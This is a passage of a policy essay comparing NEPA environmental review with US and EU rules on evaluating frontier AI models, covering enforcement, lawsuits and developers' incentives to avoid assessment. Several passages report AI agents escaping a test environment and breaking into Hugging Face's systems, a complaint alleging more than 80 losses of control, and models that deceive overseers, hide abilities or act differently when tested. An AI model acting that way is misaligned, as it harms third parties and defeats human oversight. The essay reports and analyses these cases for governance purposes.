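| 1. Reasons on the record | Yes; it comes from general administrative law | Yes, including in Alaska, Montana and Wyoming since mid-2025 | A new explanation, and sometimes a canceled approval |
| 2. A finding on each condition of an exemption | Yes, but agencies can loosen conditions they wrote themselves | Yes, when the agency makes no finding; seldom when it makes a reasonable one | The missing finding, or an ordinary study |
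| 3. Alternatives | Yes; it is in the statute | Occasionally; agencies won eight of nine appeals in 2025 | A wider study; in Wyoming also a canceled approval, though drilling continued |
| 4. Supplementation | Only while the agency has a decision left to make | Less often than the overall figures suggest; the agency won the first appeal after *Seven County* | A further study, which may come too late |
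| 5. Public notice and comment | Partly; the statute guarantees comments only at the start of an EIS | Seldom, and the result now depends on each agency's procedures | Another chance to comment, or a clearer study |

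## Who can enforce a duty to evaluate AI models

Outsiders built most of NEPA's safeguards by suing public agencies, but such lawsuits are mostly unavailable for AI. Those plaintiffs used the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which covers only agencies, defined as authorities of the US government. A company that releases a model after a careless evaluation is not an agency, so a judge cannot set the release aside under the APA.

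A judge can review a mining company's environmental study because an agency relied on it when issuing a permit, and the judge can cancel that permit. No federal statute requires a permit to release an AI model. People injured by a model can sue the developer for damages, but only after the harm, and they have to prove that the model caused it.

That leaves enforcement mainly to public officials, who have some advantages over NEPA plaintiffs. A state that sues a developer can demand documents and question witnesses, whereas a NEPA case is normally decided on the agency's own file. *Seven County* requires judges to defer to agencies, but it doesn't require them to defer to private companies. However, officials can decline to act, and outsiders usually cannot force them to.

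### Who can act, and for how much

| Law | Who enforces it? | What is a breach? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state attorney general | Not following the company's own safety framework; a missing report; a materially false or misleading statement; an unreported critical incident | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state attorney general | Breaking the act's duties on safety plans, reports and incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
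| EU AI Act, enforceable against providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Intentional or negligent breach of a provider's duties; refusing documents, access or an ordered measure | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European maximum is much higher. A company with annual sales of €20 billion could owe €600 million. California's penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that can be fined. *California SB 53* (2025), as copied in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, also requires smaller frontier developers to publish reports, but its penalty clause does not mention them. The clause also does not explain how to count violations, so a judge would have to decide whether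 selling a model for 100 days without a proper report is one violation or many.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes the theory behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. The checking is less developed. A 2025 draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law requires none. Companies may also redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years, which preserves the evidence for an investigator.

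New York's amendment of March 2026 reduced the act's maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. The final version also omits the outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that a new state office will be able to write binding rules under the act. Those rules could set minimum standards that California leaves to each company.

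The AI Office has the widest powers. It can demand a developer's documents and, if they are not enough, test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. Companies that build products on a model may file a complaint against its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a danger. Ordinary citizens have no comparable formal role. A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

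No fine under these new powers was publicly known in early December 2026, but the AI Office had received at least one important report. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, and contrasts that with doubts about whether American state laws suit such events.

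SB 53 shows why people have those doubts. A company must report stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone is hurt. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in at another company's servers normally meets none of these conditions. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might have had to report the July attack under that category, but only if the models had also deceived OpenAI.

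Developers can also challenge the duties themselves in court. xAI has challenged a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. In July 2026 the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief in the appeal, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that the public needs this kind of information. If the Ninth Circuit rules broadly for xAI, companies could try xAI's argument against the reports that SB 53 requires.

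### What employees may report

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to any employee who reports through it.

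SB 53's one clear private right of action allows covered employees to sue if they suffer retaliation. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. But the new protection does not cover talking to a newspaper, which is how the public learned of OpenAI's shortened tests. Employees SB 53 does not cover have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's final act omits whistleblower protection. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

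### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, meaning it might enable serious cyberattacks.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then argued that OpenAI's framework required further safeguards once the model reached this category. These had to protect against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release. If the group was right, OpenAI broke state law, because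 SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

OpenAI replied that the duty applies only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It accepted that the framework was ambiguous and said it had explained its reading in the system card. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

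The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings of how well models complete tasks on their own. It argued that OpenAI could not show that the new model lacked this ability, and should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me."

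OpenAI did better than the Fish and Wildlife Service did with the Nebraska power line in that it identified a condition, made a finding on it and published the finding with the release. But the framework may not have contained that condition. If the framework called for the safeguards whenever a model reached the high category, OpenAI could not remove that duty by explaining in a system card what it had meant.

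Judges face the same problem when an agency interprets its own regulation. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), which still stands, the Supreme Court told judges to accept the agency's reading only if the text is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable, official and based on the agency's expertise. OpenAI's reading might pass some of those tests, but judges defer to agencies because Congress gave agencies the job of filling gaps in their regulations. A California judge would have no such reason to defer to a company.

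SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This could protect OpenAI from a claim that it had misrepresented its compliance. But the exception doesn't cover failing to follow the framework, so an honest misreading could still cost the company up to $1 million per violation.

No California finding or penalty on this release was known by early December. The state attorney general's office told Fortune that it would enforce the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project could only complain, whereas a NEPA challenger in the same position could have sued and, after a year or two, received a ruling on what the disputed wording meant.

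In September the group made a second accusation: that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This accusation would be much easier to prove than one that depends on a disputed reading, because a judge would only need to establish what OpenAI had promised to publish and whether it had done so.

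Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a low floor because a company may adopt almost any plan as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The law therefore gives developers a reason to write vaguer plans. If OpenAI's framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards" for capable models, the Midas Project would have had little to accuse it of. Because a company has 30 days to publish a changed framework, outsiders may also be comparing a release with a plan that no longer applies.

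### California's lawsuit

The attack on Hugging Face led to the first major state case over how a developer tests its models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16.

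California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Bonta claims that OpenAI had removed safeguards from experimental models, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to him, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies and of answering his subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages.

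No court has tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major developer has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Under those older laws, Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, while SB 53 provides for a fine. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break another statute, so the state could use it to enforce SB 53's duties too. For a public nuisance claim, the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares,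 but it doesn't have to show a broken promise. Courts have hardly begun to decide how that standard applies to AI.

If Bonta wins, a judge would for the first time set conditions on how a frontier developer evaluates its models. The harm in this case came from a pre-release evaluation, and a law that focuses on published reports does little to prevent such harm.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By early December, Bonta and a state senator were proposing a further bill to slow AI development and manage its risks (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

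### Holding companies to their promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a developer without an AI-specific law, because federal law already prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

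In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) adds that Anthropic expects the inquiry might bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

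If a developer publishes a framework promising to test whether each major model can help with biological weapons, and then releases one untested, the FTC could call the promise deceptive. The company might answer that almost no customers choose a chatbot because of its biology tests. The FTC generally presumes that an express claim matters to customers, so this defense would be stronger for a sentence deep in a technical report than for a safety claim on the company's home page.

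The FTC often cannot fine a company for a first deception. It usually negotiates an order, typically lasting 20 years, and can seek heavy penalties if the company violates it. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. An order also has to be specific. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to make its data security reasonable, because it did not specify what the laboratory had to do. An order to evaluate models "adequately" could fail for the same reason, while an order to run the tests listed in a framework would be clearer.

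These powers still apply, but as with SB 53, a company can largely avoid them by promising little. The unfairness rule could reach further because it does not require a promise, but the FTC would have to show that skipping a test was likely to harm consumers.

### Testing by the US government

On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The center's tests include trying to get around safeguards, and its staff have found weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI later fixed.

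Carvao thinks the case for such testing is strong but that the process lacks statutory limits, clear standards, timelines, a right of appeal and protection from political interference. These gaps would matter less if the center only gave advice, but in June it became harder to describe government testing as only advisory.

At the start of that month, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model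 Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this is a licensing system in practice.

That description fits the effect on Anthropic, which could not keep selling a model the government wanted withdrawn. But a licensing regulator normally tells applicants what they must show. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

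### Could a court review these decisions?

When an agency rather than a company makes a decision, people should in principle be able to challenge it under the APA, as NEPA plaintiffs did. But the decision must be final, which requires it to have legal consequences. A test report from the Commerce Department's center has none, because the developer may release the model whatever the center finds. Someone who thought the center had missed a danger would therefore have no final decision to challenge in court.

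An order to withdraw a model does have legal consequences, but Congress has exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from APA review. If the department used that law, its main authority for export controls, a court could not overturn the order as arbitrary. A company could still argue that officials had clearly exceeded their powers, but the Supreme Court said in a 2025 case about nuclear waste that such claims rarely succeed.

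Constitutional claims have better prospects, and *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) is one of the most useful precedents. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up four wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond before losing its property. The ruling still stands. A developer ordered to withdraw a model could make the same argument, but it would first have to show that the order took away property the Constitution protects.

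So a court might require the government to disclose some of its evidence without deciding whether the evidence was good enough. Even that disclosure would help only the developer. Members of the public can request the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the government refuses, but the act lets agencies withhold classified material and companies' confidential information, which probably covers most of a model evaluation. Lawsuits are also slow. Anthropic's models were back after 19 days, long before a court would normally have reached a judgment.

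Outsiders are in an even weaker position if the government does nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), also still good law, the Supreme Court held that an agency's decision not to enforce a law is presumed unreviewable by courts. Nobody could use the APA to make the Commerce Department withdraw a dangerous model unless a statute specified when the department had to do so.

### When the evaluator misses the deadline

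In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would make the center's tests compulsory for the most capable models. The center would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If it did not finish testing on time, for instance because it lacked staff or computers, developers "should be permitted to deploy without penalty."

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) calls this clause the crux of the proposal. The center would be most likely to miss a deadline when several companies submitted powerful models at once, so the requirement would be weakest when there was the most to test. Khan accepts that there is value in denying one government office a veto over releases. But the remaining protections are publicity and liability, and neither can reverse a catastrophe. She suggests funding the center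 to match its workload, or giving it a limited extension when it runs late.

Environmental law has tried several kinds of deadline:

- Under the Clean Water Act, a state that takes more than a year to decide whether a federally licensed project meets its water standards loses its say. California and Oregon avoided this for a decade by agreeing with the owner of dams on the Klamath River that it would withdraw and resubmit the same request every year. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit held that the states had lost their say anyway.
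- The offshore leasing law gave officials 30 days to act on BP's plan for the Macondo well, and they approved it without a new study.
- Under the 2023 amendments to NEPA, a sponsor whose study is late can ask a judge to set a new deadline, normally within 90 days. The project still has to wait for the study.

All three rules are still in force. The NEPA version is closest to Khan's extension, and it shows that a law can protect applicants from endless delay without treating silence as approval.

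OpenAI's proposal would also replace state laws on the same risks, including SB 53. Khan warns that Congress could cancel those laws immediately, while the center would need years to develop tests for some of the dangers, such as losing control of a model. Meanwhile, there would be no working state or federal duty. Anthropic published a competing proposal eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Congress had adopted neither proposal by early December. If Congress gave the center real power to refuse a release, the center's decisions would have legal consequences. Developers and affected outsiders might then be able to challenge those decisions under the APA, unless Congress excluded them from review.

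### Environmental safeguards and their AI equivalents

The first five safeguards are ordered by how well American courts enforce them. The last two concern who can go to court and what happens after a breach. Some developers do more than the rules require, such as giving outside evaluators access to internal systems, but they can end these voluntary arrangements.

| Safeguard under NEPA | Closest equivalent for frontier models | Present or absent? |
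|---|---|---|
| Reasons on the record | Published reports under SB 53; a fuller report to the AI Office under the EU's Code of Practice | Partly present; a judge examines them only if an official acts or the developer sues |
| A finding on each condition of an exemption | The explanation a company gives the AI Office when it treats a model as "similarly safe or safer" | Present in the EU Code; absent from SB 53 |
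| Alternatives | No general duty to compare a full release with a delay or a release to fewer users | Absent |
| Supplementation | Updated reports under the EU Code; a new report in California when the developer considers a model "substantially modified" | Present in the EU Code; weak in California |
| Public notice and comment | A published report, usually on the day of release | Comment before release is absent |
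| Lawsuits by affected outsiders | Complaints to the AI Office by companies that build on a model; employees' suits over retaliation | Absent for the general public |
| Vacatur | A Commission order to restrict or withdraw a model | Present in the EU but not known to have been used; SB 53 provides only for fines |

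## Does the environmental record predict what AI developers will do?

In most places an AI developer needs no permit to release a model, and few outsiders can sue over a poor evaluation. Developers therefore have more room than project sponsors to avoid a full assessment, but they may not use it. The environmental record helps to predict what they will do only if the two fields are alike in the ways that matter. The argument that they are has three premises:

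1. Sponsors and agencies avoid full environmental assessment because of the system's structure. A full review costs much more than a light one, the party that wants the approval controls most of the facts, and the line between light and full review is open to interpretation.
2. The evaluation of frontier models has the same structure.
3. A similar structure leads to similar avoidance.

Avoidance here means arranging or describing a project so that it gets a lighter or later assessment than its likely effects call for. It can be lawful, and nobody has to intend harm.

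### Earlier uses of the comparison

Scholars have borrowed from NEPA to regulate digital technology for more than a decade. Froomkin (2015), in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*, proposed that anyone planning mass surveillance in public spaces, including a private company, should first publish a "Privacy Impact Notice". He copied NEPA's staged review, its categorical exclusions and the right to sue over an incomplete study. He also warned that officials seldom check whether a sponsor kept its promises to reduce the damage, and that a years-long review could outlast the technology it concerns, so he wanted regular follow-up reports and notices that expire. Some of the NEPA provisions he copied have weakened since 2025.

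In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues applied impact assessment to algorithms that public agencies use. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, considered its use for private companies. He took two aims from NEPA: to make designers think about harm early, and to create a written record that lawmakers can learn from. He expected companies to undermine the first aim, because only they have the necessary knowledge, and the profit motive and fear of liability would shape how they used it. But he thought the written record would be useful even if companies complied only in part. Frontier AI offers some support for this, since legislators have made parts of the companies' own published frameworks compulsory.

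*Assembling Accountability* (2021), written by Emanuel Moss and colleagues for the research institute Data & Society, compares environmental assessment with fiscal, human rights, data protection and privacy assessments. It identifies ten components that all five share, such as a triggering event, a time frame and a body that can pass judgment, and lists ways each can fail. For example, Moss and colleagues expect companies to "game" the trigger if a law has too many exemptions. They also warn about late assessments and laws that let a company decide how to show its own compliance. They do not count voluntary audits as accountability, because the company then answers only to itself. They base these warnings on a study of how the systems work, and did not measure how often each failure occurs.

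Most of this work predates the evaluation of frontier models and deals with surveillance or with unfair decisions about jobs, loans and benefits. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2024) is closer, because it uses NEPA as a model for weighing the harms that testing itself can cause. It repeats the criticism that environmental studies predict poorly and are rarely followed up. In 2026, Resources for the Future compared AI with climate and energy policy but did not use NEPA. It argued that even a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe justifies legislation, and that executives should not decide alone which models to release.

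### Why sponsors avoid a full review

In 2003 a federal task force estimated that an EIS typically cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and an EA between $5,000 and $200,000. For a large project, the delay usually costs more than the study. A sponsor that cares only about money will avoid the full review if:

savings from the lighter review > cost of rearranging the project + (chance of losing in court × loss from losing)

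Suppose a quarry would be worth $100 million to its owner if work began today, and the owner discounts future money by 8 percent a year. A full environmental study that delays work by two years reduces that value to about $86 million. If the full study also costs $1 million more than a short one, avoiding it saves about $15 million. The owner can avoid it by splitting the quarry into smaller projects, but this adds $2 million in extra applications and awkward construction, and losing in court would cost $50 million. With a 10 percent chance of losing, avoidance costs $7 million on average, which is less than it saves. With a 30 percent chance, it costs $17 million, and the full study is cheaper.

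Some evidence supports this account. British developers sized their solar farms just below the limit at which a slower national process began. When researchers in Gujarat changed who chose, paid and checked pollution auditors, the auditors reported very different results. This is the best evidence that it matters who controls the facts. Project splitting also appears in Ireland, Italy and Spain, whose laws and courts differ from America's, so it is not just a product of American litigation.

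Froomkin says there are few EISs because sponsors can structure their projects, or write their first documents, so that they do not need one. He gives two interpretations of the mitigated finding, in which a sponsor avoids the full study by promising to reduce the damage. Critics call it a way to evade the law. Defenders call it a success, because fear of an EIS has made the sponsor design a less harmful project. Each interpretation can be true of some projects. Because the full study costs more, sponsors have a reason to qualify for lighter review, and they can do so by reducing the damage, such as by moving a road away from a wetland, or by hiding it, such as by leaving the wetland off the map.

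However, the detailed evidence comes mostly from lawsuits. People sue over the worst cases, and lawsuits miss avoidance that nobody notices, so this evidence can't show how often sponsors avoid review. The cases show which methods work and why someone would use them, which supports only a modest version of the first premise, that some sponsors will avoid a full review when doing so benefits them.

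### Too much review, or too little?

Many critics of NEPA think its main failure is delay and excess paperwork. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Litigating the Future* (2025) describes NEPA as a simple disclosure rule that grew into a "monstrous veto point". *Redesigning NEPA Regulation to Unleash American Energy*, a policy proposal, reports that 95 to 99 percent of environmental assessments end in a finding of no significant impact, and concludes that agencies should replace many of them with categorical exclusions. If these critics are right, a sponsor who seeks a lighter review is usually avoiding waste, and the lighter review is usually correct.

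The 95 to 99 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A finding of no significant impact is a forecast, and agencies rarely check whether it came true. Some findings also depended on conditions that officials attached after the EA revealed a problem. If an agency excludes the whole class, it may never discover such problems. The proposal partly addresses this by recommending that agencies consider standard safeguards and permit conditions when they create an exclusion, and that they keep checking for unusual cases.

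The proposal would let an agency exclude a class of actions from detailed environmental review if more than about 70 percent of similar past projects had received a finding of no significant impact. Almost three in ten of those past projects could have needed a full study, and only the check for extraordinary circumstances would catch a future project that needed one.

The same document also shows how much a change of wording can affect which projects need assessment. It advises agencies to redefine three terms in the law, and suggests treating federal money as substantial at about 25 percent of a project's cost. A sponsor could then stay below the threshold by asking for 24 percent. The document would also exclude expansions of less than 20 percent of a facility's existing area. If officials measured each expansion against the facility's current size, a plant could grow by 19 percent four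 times and double in area without an EA.

Froomkin takes a middle position. He accepts that studies can be bloated and slow, but points out that NEPA imposes costs on purpose. It requires the government or the project's sponsor to collect information that opponents, who usually have less money, would otherwise have to find. Whether the requirement is justified depends on whether the information is worth the cost.

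The critics are right that light review suits most actions, so the number of exclusions is a poor measure of abuse. But this does not refute the first premise. Agencies that fear lawsuits write longer studies, which widen the cost gap between full and light review and give sponsors more reason to avoid full review. If an EIS took three months, far fewer sponsors would try to avoid one.

AI developers face fewer lawsuits over their evaluations than agencies do under NEPA, so they have less reason to pad a system card. Their tests are also narrower than the assessments some AI laws require. Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* objects to laws like Colorado's, which require companies to consider in advance how a system might disadvantage any of a long list of groups. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon is hard, but it is a more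 limited task. The excess paperwork seen under NEPA is therefore less likely to carry over to frontier AI than the avoidance of assessment is.

### Does AI evaluation have the same structure?

| Feature | Environmental assessment | Frontier-model evaluation | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost gap | Weeks for an exclusion, often years for an EIS | Days for quick checks, weeks for a full evaluation | Much smaller in time, but each week can cost more |
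| Control of the facts | The sponsor knows its plans; outsiders can visit the site and take samples | The developer holds the model and its training records; outsiders can test only what they can access | Developers have more control |
| Open boundary | "Significant", "normally" | "Substantially modified", "materially undermined" | Close |
| Who decides? | A public agency, which may favor the project | The developer | Developers have more control |

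The comparison with environmental review is weakest on how much a developer gains by avoiding assessment. Evaluations take weeks, so avoiding one saves much less time than avoiding an EIS. A developer that tests throughout training may not have to delay its release at all. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that risk assessment is already part of planning a large training run, and that sharing it with a government would add no significant burden.

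Even a short delay can be expensive for an AI developer. Suppose a new model would bring in $5.2 billion a year, or $100 million a week. A four-week evaluation that delayed the release would postpone $400 million in sales. A quarry owner can still sell the stone after a delay, but a rival may overtake an AI model within six months, and four weeks is about 15 percent of that period. California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would equal less than two hours of these sales. The developer's loss would be smaller than $400 million, since revenue is not profit and customers may buy the model a month later, but even a small fraction of that amount could exceed the fine.

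The objection holds where a law only requires a company to report on tests it was going to run anyway. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding American proposals on frontier AI have failed while more moderate ones became law, so the legal cost gap in the United States is still small. It would grow if regulators required independent tests or approval before release. On this argument, developers should do little to avoid light duties and more as the duties become expensive. This also fits the lack of public evidence that any developer has deliberately split an upgrade.

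The comparison is stronger on who controls the facts. Froomkin noted that anyone can measure pollution by sampling air or water, but nobody outside an organization can see how it stores and combines data. But a regulator with access to the records could check data collection more easily than a physical process, because the system already records what it collects. AI resembles surveillance in both respects. The developer's computers can record exactly how much computation a training run used and when employees began using the model, but outsiders cannot measure either for themselves.

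Government testers could check more for themselves, but the US testing center has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls inadequate. The budget is less than a sixth of what OpenAI's chief executive said GPT-4 cost to train.

A developer can also choose measurements that suit it. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) warned that organizations may define impacts as numbers that are convenient for them but far removed from the harm people experience. A poor choice of test is harder to recognize as avoidance in AI than in environmental assessment, because AI evaluators have had only a few years to work out what to measure, while environmental officials have decades of argument and research about what to measure in a river.

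The boundary of what AI rules would cover is at least as open to interpretation as NEPA's. In a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan points out that OpenAI's proposed federal law relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. She compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after that law, the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

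A threshold set at a fixed amount of computation is harder to reinterpret. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and favors letting officials replace the measure as well as change the number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports using computation as a first filter that leads to a closer look, much as a certain level of contamination leads the Environmental Protection Agency to do a fuller ecological study. But with a fixed threshold, developers also know how much computation they can use without an assessment.

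The second premise therefore holds for control of the facts and for the open boundary. It holds for the cost gap only when an evaluation delays a release or requires work the developer would not otherwise do.

### Would developers respond in the same way?

If structure matters, avoidance should also appear in other fields that copied impact assessment, and there is some evidence that it does. Canada requires its government agencies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire of about 60 items, before they use automated decision-making. Selbst notes doubts about how often they do so, and cites a newspaper report in which the privacy commissioner said the defence department had skirted the rules. He also describes the human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned for Myanmar only after its platform had helped to spread violence there. These examples have the same selection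 problem as the court cases, but they show that avoidance and delay also occur outside construction projects.

NEPA binds agencies, while AI duties fall on companies, which can lose customers and face claims for damages. Publicity can change behavior. Froomkin describes how police in Seattle used a $2.6 million federal grant to install a wireless network that could track people's phones. After a local newspaper revealed what it could do, the police quickly announced that they were switching it off. Officials in New York promised within hours of a news report to remove tracking devices from phone booths. In both cases, though, reporters found equipment that was already installed, and an AI developer that skipped a test would leave no such physical evidence.

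Liability may also restrain developers. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards already have some legal force, because American courts can treat them as evidence of reasonable care. In a 1932 case, judges held tugboat owners responsible for lost cargo because the tugs had no working radio receivers, although many other tugs had none either. Under that principle, which still holds, a developer that skipped a cheap and useful test could be negligent even if its rivals had skipped it too.

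But a victim must show that the missing test caused the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay. Fear of liability can also discourage a company from looking for dangers, since a written warning may later be used as evidence against it. Kierans and colleagues think good records protect responsible developers, and they may be right about a company that acts on what it finds. They also cite research which found that Japan's nuclear industry, before the Fukushima disaster, formally complied with the rules while practicing "strategic overlooking" of inconvenient knowledge. The nuclear operators also had reputations to lose, as did BP before the Macondo blowout, but that did not prevent either disaster.

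There are some reasons to expect better from AI developers. A handful of companies build the most capable models and release new ones every few months, so a regulator can get to know each company, whereas no official could follow 100,000 federal actions a year that closely. A company that misleads an evaluator may also need the same evaluator's help a few months later. Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes reassessed products that they could have presented as minor changes. However, developers also learn from repeated dealings which explanations their regulators accept.

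The comparison with dams fails most clearly for hosted models, because a developer can withdraw one if a late test goes badly. It still holds for published weights, which a developer can't withdraw, and for harm done during testing, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Unlike a dam, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested, so even a developer that tries to evaluate its model properly can reach the wrong conclusion.

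The third premise is sound as a claim about tendencies, but it cannot be used to predict what a particular company will do. Developers have the opportunity to avoid evaluations and, when an evaluation is expensive, a motive. Avoidance could still be rarer and less harmful than it is in environmental law, because developers have reputations to protect and can withdraw a model.

### Six predictions

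These predictions run to the end of 2028. Innocent causes could produce some of the same patterns. For example, companies also release frequent updates because customers like them. The most useful evidence would be a change that begins when a duty takes effect, or that appears only among models close to a legal boundary.

1. As full evaluations become more expensive, developers will describe a growing share of their releases as updates to models they have already assessed. The prediction fails if the share of releases with a full new assessment stays level or rises after the duties become heavier.

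2. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice will claim that most of their new models, apart from their most capable ones, are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model for at least one type of risk. Figures from the AI Office showing that companies seldom make this claim, or usually bring in outside evaluators anyway, would count against it.

3. After the first penalty or settlement over a broken safety framework in California, large developers will replace some of their specific promises with general ones. If their next frameworks keep or add numbers, deadlines and named tests, the threat of a fine has not had this effect.

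4. The time between a model's first extensive use inside the company and its first published assessment will grow, because the main reporting duties begin at release. Evaluators with inside access could measure it. A shrinking gap would be evidence against the prediction, and so would a new habit of publishing assessments before wide internal use.

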